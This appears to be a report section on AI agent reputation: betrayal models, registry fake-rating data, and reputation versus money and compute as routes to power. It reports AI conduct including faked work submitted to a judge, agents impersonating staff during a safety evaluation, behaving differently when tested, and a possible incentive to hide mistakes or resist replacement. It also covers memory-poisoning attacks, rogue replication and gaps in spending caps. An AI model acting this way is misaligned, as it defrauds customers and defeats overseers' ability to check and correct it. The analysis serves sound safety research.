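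In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount however good its record is. Real customers entrust more money to an agent with a better record, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. The table lists the model's main quantities and their values for the illustrative agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative agent |
|---|---|---|
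| F | Reputation level: how good the agent's ratings are, from 0 to 1 | Already established |
| M | Record depth: how much evidence supports the ratings, from 0 to 1 | Already established |
| v(F, M) | Volume: the money customers entrust to the agent each period | $1,000 |
| f | Fee, as a share of volume | 5% |
| θ | Extractable share: how much of the volume a betrayal would take | 50% |
| κᴿ | Restart cost | $100 |
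| κˢ | Stake the agent forfeits if it cheats, as a share of volume | 0 or 30% |
| β | Discount factor | 0.92 |

Separating F from M distinguishes a perfect average from three customers from a perfect average from three thousand. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set volume equal to the square root of F × M. An agent with F and M both at 0.9 gets 90% of the largest possible volume, while an agent with the same ratings but M at 0.01 gets about 9%.

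In each period the agent either works honestly or betrays its customers. Honest work earns the fee, minus the cost of doing the job well and of keeping the stake locked up, and the agent's reputation gradually moves towards the quality of its work. Betrayal brings in the stolen money, minus the stake and the restart cost, and leaves the agent in a worse position. It should betray if

(θ − κˢ)v − κᴿ + β × (future value after betrayal) > fv − costs + β × (future value after honest work)

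Volume is on both sides of this comparison. A better reputation increases the fees the agent can expect from honesty, but it also increases the amount it can take today. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to betray grows with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − β)

The agent can steal an extra dollar of volume once, which gains it θ, or keep earning a fee f on it, which is worth f / (1 − β) in total, where β is the discount factor. For the illustrative agent, stealing the extra dollar is worth 50 cents and the fees are worth 62.5 cents, so growth makes honesty more attractive. If the discount factor is 0.88, the fees are worth only about 42 cents, and each new customer makes stealing more tempting. A long clean record is then less reassuring, because the agent may be waiting until it has enough to steal.

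In one of Gatta and colleagues' examples, the fee is 6%, the extractable share is 70% and the discount factor is 0.9. Their formula for very slow-moving reputations implies that an agent with no stake would betray once its volume passed about 45% of the maximum. In that limit, an agent that starts again under a new name never rebuilds its reputation, so betrayal amounts to taking the proceeds and leaving the market. A stake of 10% of volume would be enough to prevent betrayal at every level of reputation.

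They also solved the full model by computer for a grid of 300 reputation levels and 300 record depths. When the stake was larger or the agent was more patient, betrayal was generally the best choice for fewer of these combinations. Their simple formula was accurate when each round of feedback changed reputation by 0.1% of the gap, but unreliable at 10% or 20%.

Another result is that betrayal was usually more attractive when the agent could keep its old name with a worse score than when it had to start again under a new one, because one terrible rating barely changes a long record. If an agent has 500 ratings that average 98 out of 100, a zero lowers the average only to 97.8. Buyers on eBay also paid little attention to complaints that they had to click to see. This is an argument for making a serious betrayal count for much more than one bad rating, or for suspending the agent. It does not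 mean that customers are safer when agents can change names freely.

Gatta and colleagues found that larger stakes also reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work, because locking up the money makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Effort also falls as ratings improve, since there is less left to gain, and rises with the depth of the record. They did not test this theory, which assumes an agent that maximises its income, on data from real agents.

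### What a restart is worth

The illustrative agent can now come back. Suppose a new name costs $100 to set up and brings in nothing for five periods, after which the agent recovers its full volume. A betrayal followed by honest work is worth

500 − 100 + 0.92⁶ × 625 ≈ $779

This is a minimum, because the agent could betray its new customers too.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay honest | $625 |
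| Betray once and never return | $500 |
| Betray once, return and then stay honest | $779 |
| Betray again each time a new name recovers | $1,016 |
| Betray once and forfeit a 30% stake, return and then stay honest | $479 |

If the agent can return under a new name, its best choice changes from honesty to betrayal. The stake makes honesty the best choice again. A stake of just over 15% of volume would be enough, ignoring the cost of holding it. Without a stake, the market would have to keep the new name out of business for 12 periods instead of five to make honesty the best choice.

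These figures assume that somebody always catches the agent. An undetected betrayal is worth $1,075, because the agent keeps the $500 and carries on working without losing its name or its stake. Even the 30% stake deters the agent only if more than about three quarters of betrayals are detected. Fraud that customers notice only months later, such as slightly bad financial advice, could therefore be profitable even when open theft is not.

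A stake can also fail to deter betrayal if it costs too much to hold. If locking up $300 cost the agent 10% every period, its honest profit would fall from $50 to $20. Honesty would then be worth $250 and betrayal about $252. Gatta and colleagues rule out holding costs this high and leave very large stakes for later research. A market could reduce the problem by paying interest on deposits.

Escrow reduces the temptation by leaving the agent with less to steal. A third party holds the customer's payment until someone confirms that the work is done. If escrow reduced the extractable share from 50% to 10%, betrayal would be worth about $379 to the illustrative agent, even without a stake. But escrow protects only the payment, so an agent that needs access to a customer's bank account to do its job can still empty the account.

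### Whether an agent has anything to lose

The calculations so far assume that whoever decides whether to betray cares about future income. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that eight conditions for reputation to work, including this one, do not hold for agents built on language models.

| Condition | Requirement | How an agent may fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still the same one next time | The operator changes the model under the same name |
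| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | The persona drifts, or a new instruction changes it |
| Iteration | The same parties keep dealing with one another | A different configuration answers each time |
| Memory | The agent and the community both remember | The operator wipes or edits the agent's files |
| Observability | Others can see or hear about its conduct | The agent behaves differently when it is being tested |
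| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing reputation hurts | Punishment does not change the model's weights |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | The operator starts a fresh copy in seconds |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing a cheat punished | Separate agents share no experience |

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary jail. An agent that is told in its instructions that it has been punished may write remorseful messages and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson when somebody clears its memory. They compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate identity states have made it hard for courts to assign responsibility. They add that an agent doesn't even have a single body that all its states share.

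The paper also describes ways to launder a reputation. An operator can change the model behind a good name, or copy a trusted agent and run an altered version. An agent can build a record through thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then exploit it on one large job. An outsider can also hijack a well-behaved agent, and the threat of a bad rating won't deter them because the agent belongs to someone else. In one attack the paper cites, researchers planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time just by sending them queries.

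Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, because several of their conditions, including behavioural continuity, can be partly met. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, changing the model behind a persona at most roughly doubled a low rate of rule-breaking, so the persona's old record was still a rough guide to its behaviour.

Reputation can also restrain an agent when new names are free, because the agent loses by switching if customers distrust every new name. Friedman and Resnick's 2001 proof shows that cooperation can continue under these conditions with some loss, although Hu and colleagues write that it proved cooperation collapses.

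The most important objection is that operators respond to sanctions even if agents do not. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, regardless of whether the model felt anything. Even operators who hide behind a pseudonym may care what people think of it. *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that the desire for esteem still influences people who use separate names online, although they can escape a bad reputation by changing names.

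Hu and colleagues accept that an identifiable operator can bear the consequences today. They expect this to become less common as agents hire other agents and the person at the end of the chain understands and controls little of what happens. Eventually some agents may have no operator at all. But this prediction depends on how people use agents, and laws or marketplace rules could require a responsible owner. Hu and colleagues discuss one such proposal, by Arbel and colleagues, for companies that AI systems run and people own.

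The objection applies less well to MJ Rathbun's operator, who was anonymous and lost very little when the agent got a bad name. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain operators most when they have money or a public name at risk, and least when they run an agent as an experiment.

Another reply to Hu and colleagues is that developers can build agents to weigh future losses, which doesn't require the agents to feel pain. A chess program doesn't fear losing its queen, but it avoids moves that would lose the queen several turns later. An agent could likewise estimate how much business it would lose after a betrayal and include that in its plans, even if its weights never changed. The model of Gatta and colleagues requires only this kind of planning.

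Current models don't reliably protect their reputations. In *CoopEval*, a reputation system produced much less cooperation than repeated games against the same partner. It also worked better when further rounds were less likely. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation should be less valuable when the future is shorter. The models' responses often expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions. These were simple games, and an agent explicitly told to protect its business might do better.

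Giving an agent a strong interest in its own future income could also give it a reason to hide mistakes from customers, and perhaps to resist an operator who wanted to replace it. Limits on what the agent can steal don't have this drawback, and they work even if the agent ignores the future. A forfeited stake can also compensate a victim, even if the threat of losing it didn't deter the agent.

### What a registry ties to a name

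*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public system for finding and judging unfamiliar agents, with records on the Ethereum blockchain. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number, its Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's customers, and its Validation Registry is for independent checks of the agent's work. The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

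An agent's number identifies a digital token in somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and links to a file that describes the agent's services. Neither the token nor the file has to name a person or company. The owner can sell the token, edit the file or change the model behind the service. A customer who loses money may therefore know which wallet held the token but have nobody to sue.

A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or that the agent is not malicious. It also leaves stakes and penalties to other services. In an online discussion of the specification, one developer objected that buying an agent's token does not guarantee the same results, and another wrote that the system is really a directory of service addresses.

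In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
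| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The live system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. This method could also flag unrelated people who used the same cryptocurrency exchange, so the true share of fake reviewers may be lower. But many of the flagged accounts also worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

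Faking a high score is very easy. On each blockchain, one perfect rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Ruining a rival's score is just as easy, because the live system accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

Cheap fake ratings make betrayal more attractive because they let an agent rebuild its reputation sooner. If the agent in the example could replace its name for almost nothing and fake a full recovery by the next period, betrayal would be worth $1,075 even when customers noticed. The stake would then have to be at least 45% of volume, which is three times as much as before and nearly as much as the agent could steal.

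So far there has been little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74. The danger would grow if buyers relied on the scores for larger purchases. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the reputation system doesn't limit how much money an automated buyer can risk based on a score.

The Validation Registry could provide evidence for penalties, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves out the registry because it contained too little to study.

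Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, using the median score instead of the average, and counting reviewers with a common source of funds as one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose separate records for different kinds of work, so that 500 successful debugging jobs would not qualify an agent to check the security of a $10 million contract. They would also require agents to post a deposit they could forfeit, and suggest a larger one for newcomers. The larger deposit would work much like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, with the same risk of excluding honest operators who have little money. Chishti and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

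*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, another proposal, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains and keep its penalties on record even if it later removed a link. This would stop an agent from leaving its bad record behind on one network, but would not by itself stop the operator from opening a new main account.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a more complete answer in 2001, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer checks each person's real identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person in each market. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the issuer can certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Customers then know that a cheat can't return with a second certified name, even though they don't know who the cheat is. For AI agents, one certificate would have to cover an operator and all its agents. The issuer would also have to check who owns each company,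 because a cheat could otherwise set up a new company and have it certified.

An operator could still change the model behind a permanent name. Hu and colleagues recommend cryptographically linking an agent's name to its exact configuration, and requiring a new evaluation and a fresh reputation after any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory. But a useful agent's memory may change every day. Under a strict version of this rule, an honest agent would repeatedly lose its reputation and have to rebuild it, so the market would need a threshold for which changes are large enough to require a fresh start.

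## How does reputation compare with money and compute as a route to power?

Discussions of AI power usually focus on money and compute, the processing power that AI systems run on. Reputation differs from both in how an agent can get, use and lose it. For example, an agent that abandons its name loses its reputation, but it can keep its money and go on renting computers.

| | Money | Compute | Reputation |
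|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to acquire | Work, gifts, speculation or theft | Money, or access to someone else's machines | Good work, attention or luck, though fake followers are cheap |
| Speed | Minutes, once somebody pays | Minutes to rent, years to build | Hours for an audience, often months for trust |
| Storage | Keeps well, apart from inflation | Unused hours vanish and chips become outdated | Fades as followers lose interest |
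| Transfer | Easy | Easy to rent out, harder to ship | The account can change hands, but trust may not follow |
| Divisibility | Into almost any amount | By the chip and the second | No natural unit |
| Loss in use | The holder can spend it only once | The hours are gone but the chips remain | Good work adds to it, and asking for favours runs it down |
| Visibility to overseers | High in banks, lower in private cryptocurrency wallets | High for large data centres, low for home computers | Follower counts are public, but trust is mostly hidden |
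| Ease of seizure | Easy in a bank, hard in a private wallet | Easy in a data centre | A platform can close the account but can't confiscate what people believe |
| Dependence on human consent | One willing seller is enough | One willing host is enough | Particular people have to agree, and they can change their minds |

The last row is probably the most important. If one shop turns away an agent with $1,000, the agent can try another, but trust helps an agent only with those who trust it. An agent that has earned one hospital's trust can't open another hospital's records unless the second hospital relies on the first one's judgment.

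Reputation is also harder to divide than money, but easier to share. An agent that splits $1,000 equally among ten recipients gives each $100, but a respected agent can endorse ten services without immediately losing any standing. It may lose some later if one of the services cheats people.

### Why compute is easier to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why governments can control compute more easily than other inputs to AI. Training or running advanced AI at scale is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance. A few companies dominate key steps in making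 chips, including the lithography that prints the finest circuits. These properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can do so.

Reputation is generally harder to detect, withhold and measure than money or compute. Anyone can find an account with a million followers, but if a small firm's bookkeepers let an agent pay invoices unchecked, people outside the firm may not know. Reputation also has no supplier who could cut an agent off, and no reliable unit of measurement. On Moltbook, for example, karma had almost no relationship with how trustworthy an agent's comments seemed.

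Reputation most resembles money and compute in its concentration, because a few platforms carry most of the attention. A government could pressure those platforms to limit an agent's audience. But closing an account removes only the agent's channel to its followers, and a private assistant that many people trust may not depend on any social platform.

Governments cannot fully control compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Small systems are a bigger gap in that control. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models. An agent that tells jokes to followers doesn't need a data centre, so controls on large amounts of compute would hardly affect it.

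### How cheaper compute changes the comparison

Compute is becoming much cheaper for an agent that needs only a fixed level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Costs fall fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

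If an agent's running costs fell 13-fold, a year of operation that costs $1,300 now would cost $100 next year, and a very small income would keep the agent going. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. A commenter on their article raises the stronger objection that finishing open-ended work also involves retries, checks and often a person who signs off the result. The commenter calls the cost of these "the price of trust" and expects it to fall much more slowly.

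Competing with the leading developers takes far more money. Epoch AI, the research group that published these cost estimates, estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. The Fartcoin that Truth Terminal's managers sold, nominally worth about $22 million, would have covered roughly five hours of that spending. Fame can pay for an agent's survival, but no known AI persona has earned enough to rival a large developer.

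Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute measured in the usual way, though demand for chips still exceeds supply. Stewart's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Human attention will not grow that fast. If agents' output grew 4.6-fold while human attention stayed the same, the attention available for each unit of output would fall by 78%. Compute would then become less effective at winning new followers, and an agent that already had an audience would hold a scarcer resource.

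### Whether an agent still needs an audience to earn

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best test of whether agents can earn money by working instead of asking for it. It gave agents real freelance projects to complete from start to finish. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. People compare each result with a paid professional's work, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) adds that the projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and that the median one took a professional 11.5 hours.

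The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a stronger successor, Fable 5.2, released that November.

Such work is profitable only if an agent succeeds often enough to cover its computing costs. The average project was worth $600, and ifeng reports that the July test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If an agent always spent $150 and clients paid only for successful work, it would need to succeed on 25% of projects to break even. Fable 5 fell short of that in July, but if success rates kept rising as fast as they had since October, the best agent would pass 25% by autumn 2026.

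| Best agent | Success rate | Expected income per project | After $150 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | −$135 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $95 | −$55 |
| Hypothetical | 40% | $240 | +$90 |

This calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and that somebody hires them. The index gives agents their jobs, but Yun, the agent that begged for its first $20, had received no orders in 26 days. A freelancer whose work failed about 84% of the time, as Fable 5's did, would also soon get bad reviews.

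An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its successful work, if it could tell which work was successful. In July the agents worked with a second AI that inspected their output as a demanding client would, and the Center for AI Safety credited this with improving quality. But ifeng reports that AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold when they replaced human judges. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model. As long as checking is this hard, clients have good reason to care about a seller's record.

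Clients may care slightly less about reputation than they used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful. A cheap agent without a record might benefit from this change, but the profiles, education, job history and ratings kept most of their predictive value, and the study covered only human freelancers.

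The jobs on which an unknown agent could build a record are also becoming rarer. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's listings in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell 29.3%, while the number of all projects fell 19.1%. Many clients who would have paid a beginner for a small job now use a chatbot themselves, so the money goes to the chatbot's developer. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), based on research with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients risk more on these projects and are likely to want evidence that the seller can finish them.

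Running a business requires even more trust. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found the plan plausible, and the model estimated that the business had a 20–40% chance of success. He stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them a poor product in return.

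*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An agent no longer needs followers to do work worth paying for, but it still needs a customer who will take the risk of hiring it, or an operator whose reputation it can use.

### Loops between the three resources

An AI agent can convert reputation, money and compute into one another. It can rent compute with money, use compute to do paid work, and spend either on advertising to attract followers. Followers can send it money or run it on their own machines. If a series of these exchanges leaves the agent with more of the resource it started with, it can repeat them to keep growing.

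Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe two of these loops in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In the capability-wealth loop, a more capable agent makes better deals, earns more, buys more compute and becomes more capable still. The report cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better results when negotiating with other agents. The rest of the loop is an extrapolation, and Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing their environment in this way at scale.

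Selling the work is probably the weakest step in the capability-wealth loop. Rival agents can rent the same cheap compute and offer lower prices. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI work on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income from each fell by 13%. Extra compute also doesn't always produce better work. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that a coding task cost an average of $6.72 with Fable 5.2 on its "high" setting and $44.70 on its maximum setting. The model scored lower on maximum than on the setting just below it.

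Reputation capture is cumulative advantage in business. Agents with high standing attract more customers and so more ratings, whatever the quality of their work. This cycle is easiest to break at the ranking that sends new customers to the agents with the most ratings, because a marketplace can change its ranking quickly. Reid and colleagues suggest capping, redistributing or completely resetting a resource, and note that this is easiest when the system itself records the resource, as with a reputation score. Past customers would still remember a famous agent after a reset, so it would probably recover faster than an unknown one.

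An audience can also pay for its own growth. Suppose each follower brings in a dollars a month, attracting a new one costs c dollars, and a share d of followers leaves each month. An agent that spends all its income on advertising will grow only if

a / c > d

An agent with 10,000 followers who each bring in one cent a month has $100 a month to spend. If each new follower costs 50 cents, it gains 200 a month, and if 3% leave, it loses 300, so its audience shrinks. To grow, it would have to attract followers for less than 33 cents each. These figures are assumptions, but turning attention into money looks like the weakest step, because most followers pay nothing. Speculation can raise income per follower enormously for a few weeks, as it did for Lobstar Wilde, but it leaves many followers with losses and may drive more of them away.

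Trust and access reinforce each other more slowly than money and compute do, because somebody has to approve each step. One refusal can stop the process, however much money or compute the agent has.

### What a spending cap misses

A spending cap is a simple way to limit what an agent can do. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on spending, computing resources and the number of copies to protect against rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself and keeps running without authorisation. These limits would interrupt the capability-wealth loop, since the agent could not spend its earnings on becoming more capable.

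Spending caps are much less effective against help that the agent doesn't pay for. Suppose an operator caps an agent's spending at $100 a day, or about $3,000 a month. If 200 admirers each run a copy of its persona on their own $20-a-month subscriptions, they add $4,000 a month of computing that doesn't appear in the agent's spending records. Lopez's essay on chatbot personas describes something close to this, in which users pasted in "seeds" and ran the resulting personas on their own accounts. Spending caps don't limit unpaid labour either. Larissa Schiavo hosted a party for the AI Village agents when they had no budget.

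Limits on activity have a similar gap. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping how often an agent acts or uses its tools, which would stop it from emailing 100,000 strangers. But an agent with 100,000 followers can reach many of them with one post, which the cap would count as one action.

Access inside an organisation is even harder to price. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI systems could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, where they already work. An agent that did this would use compute the company had bought for other purposes, so it could spend no money of its own.

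An operator could close some of these gaps by recording gifts, volunteers' hours and borrowed computing alongside money, and by requiring approval before the agent asks the public for anything. The AI Village's staff did part of this when they restricted unsolicited outreach. The approach would fail with followers who help without being asked, like the strangers who launched Lobstar Wilde's token. It would also fail if the operator wanted the agent to gain influence.

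### How theories of AI power treat reputation

The best-known arguments about AI power focus more on persuasion than reputation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six abilities that could make an AI powerful. An AI could use it to recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it or persuade a government to adopt a policy. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that capable AI systems with the wrong goals might seek power over people. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), one of his premises is that AI will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.

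The persuasion that Bostrom and Carlsmith describe is a skill, whereas reputation builds up under a particular name. An AI could persuade a guard it had never met to let it through, and experiments have shown that unfamiliar chatbots can change people's opinions. Closing an AI's account would not remove that skill. Reputation might still help a persuasive AI get people to listen in the first place, or to keep listening after it makes a mistake. An AI can also have a reputation without being persuasive, since Lobstar Wilde's largest gain in followers came from a blunder.

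Both arguments rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because it is useful for almost anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea do not establish what the argument depends on. If that is right, there is less reason to expect agents to pursue followers for their own ends. The criticism makes little difference to cases where people give an agent influence it never sought, or where an operator seeks influence through an agent.

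METR (2024), a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents (those that no person or organisation controls) multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Its researchers first thought such agents might struggle to earn enough to buy more hardware, but concluded that even fairly weak agents could find income in many areas. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a short summary, mentions scams as a source of income and says that shutting down hidden groups of agents would probably be impractical. METR still gave a specific test for this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy.

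A rogue agent of this kind would have little use for a famous name. A large audience would make it easier to find, and the authorities could close its platform accounts. Scams mostly exploit trust that victims already have in a bank, an employer or a relative, and agents may not find it difficult to do the same. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, during another company's safety evaluation, AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. METR's analysis therefore weakens the case that an agent needs its own reputation to survive, but makes stolen reputations look more important.

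Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any agent seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depend on human work and participation. If AI does more of that work, institutions could respond less to what people want, even if no AI is hostile and no single breakthrough occurs. Each step could look reasonable to the person taking it, such as a manager who lets a reliable system approve loans.

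Trust is central to this process, although no individual agent has to accumulate it. The manager might trust the product, the developer or AI in general. A spending cap would not help, because nobody is overspending, and neither would catching deceptive agents. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Major social disruption might slow AI development or provoke resistance. Hardly anyone in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted an AI to make their community's decisions, which is also some evidence against an easy handover. But people can hand over a great deal of decision-making through small conveniences without ever being asked that question.

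### Reputation as a way to the first money and compute

One claim is that reputation matters to AI agents mainly before they can support themselves. An agent with no customers or savings may have little to offer except companionship. Truth Terminal fits this claim well, because its early posts won it a $50,000 gift.

The claim is becoming weaker as agents improve. Agents complete a growing share of freelance projects, which gives them more ways to earn money, and the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling steeply, so they need less money to start. Many also start with an operator's money, as Lobstar Wilde did, and an agent willing to break the law could use scams. Reputation still helps an agent get its first customers, but a few satisfied clients or an operator's existing account would work as well as 100,000 followers.

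### Where money cannot buy consent

Reputation may matter most when an agent needs consent from someone who will not sell it. A matplotlib maintainer who took $500 to merge a change would betray the project's users, and an offer of money would be a good reason to reject the change. Buying votes is illegal in most democracies. A hospital should want evidence that an agent is safe with patients' records, however much the agent's operator offers to pay.

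Money often fails in these examples, but they don't show that reputation succeeds. Some projects ban autonomous agents, and Kai Gritun had contributions merged but is not known to have gained maintainer rights. The recorded successes involve smaller favours, such as an evening of hosting. Organisations with more to lose tend to rely more on rules, contracts and a person they can hold responsible.

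An operator can also use money to obtain consent indirectly. If a hospital would never admit the operator's agent, the operator could buy the software company that already supplies the hospital, as long as the hospital didn't review its contract after the sale. The operator would then control trust that other people had spent years earning. The price would partly reflect that trust, so even a very rich operator would be paying for reputation.
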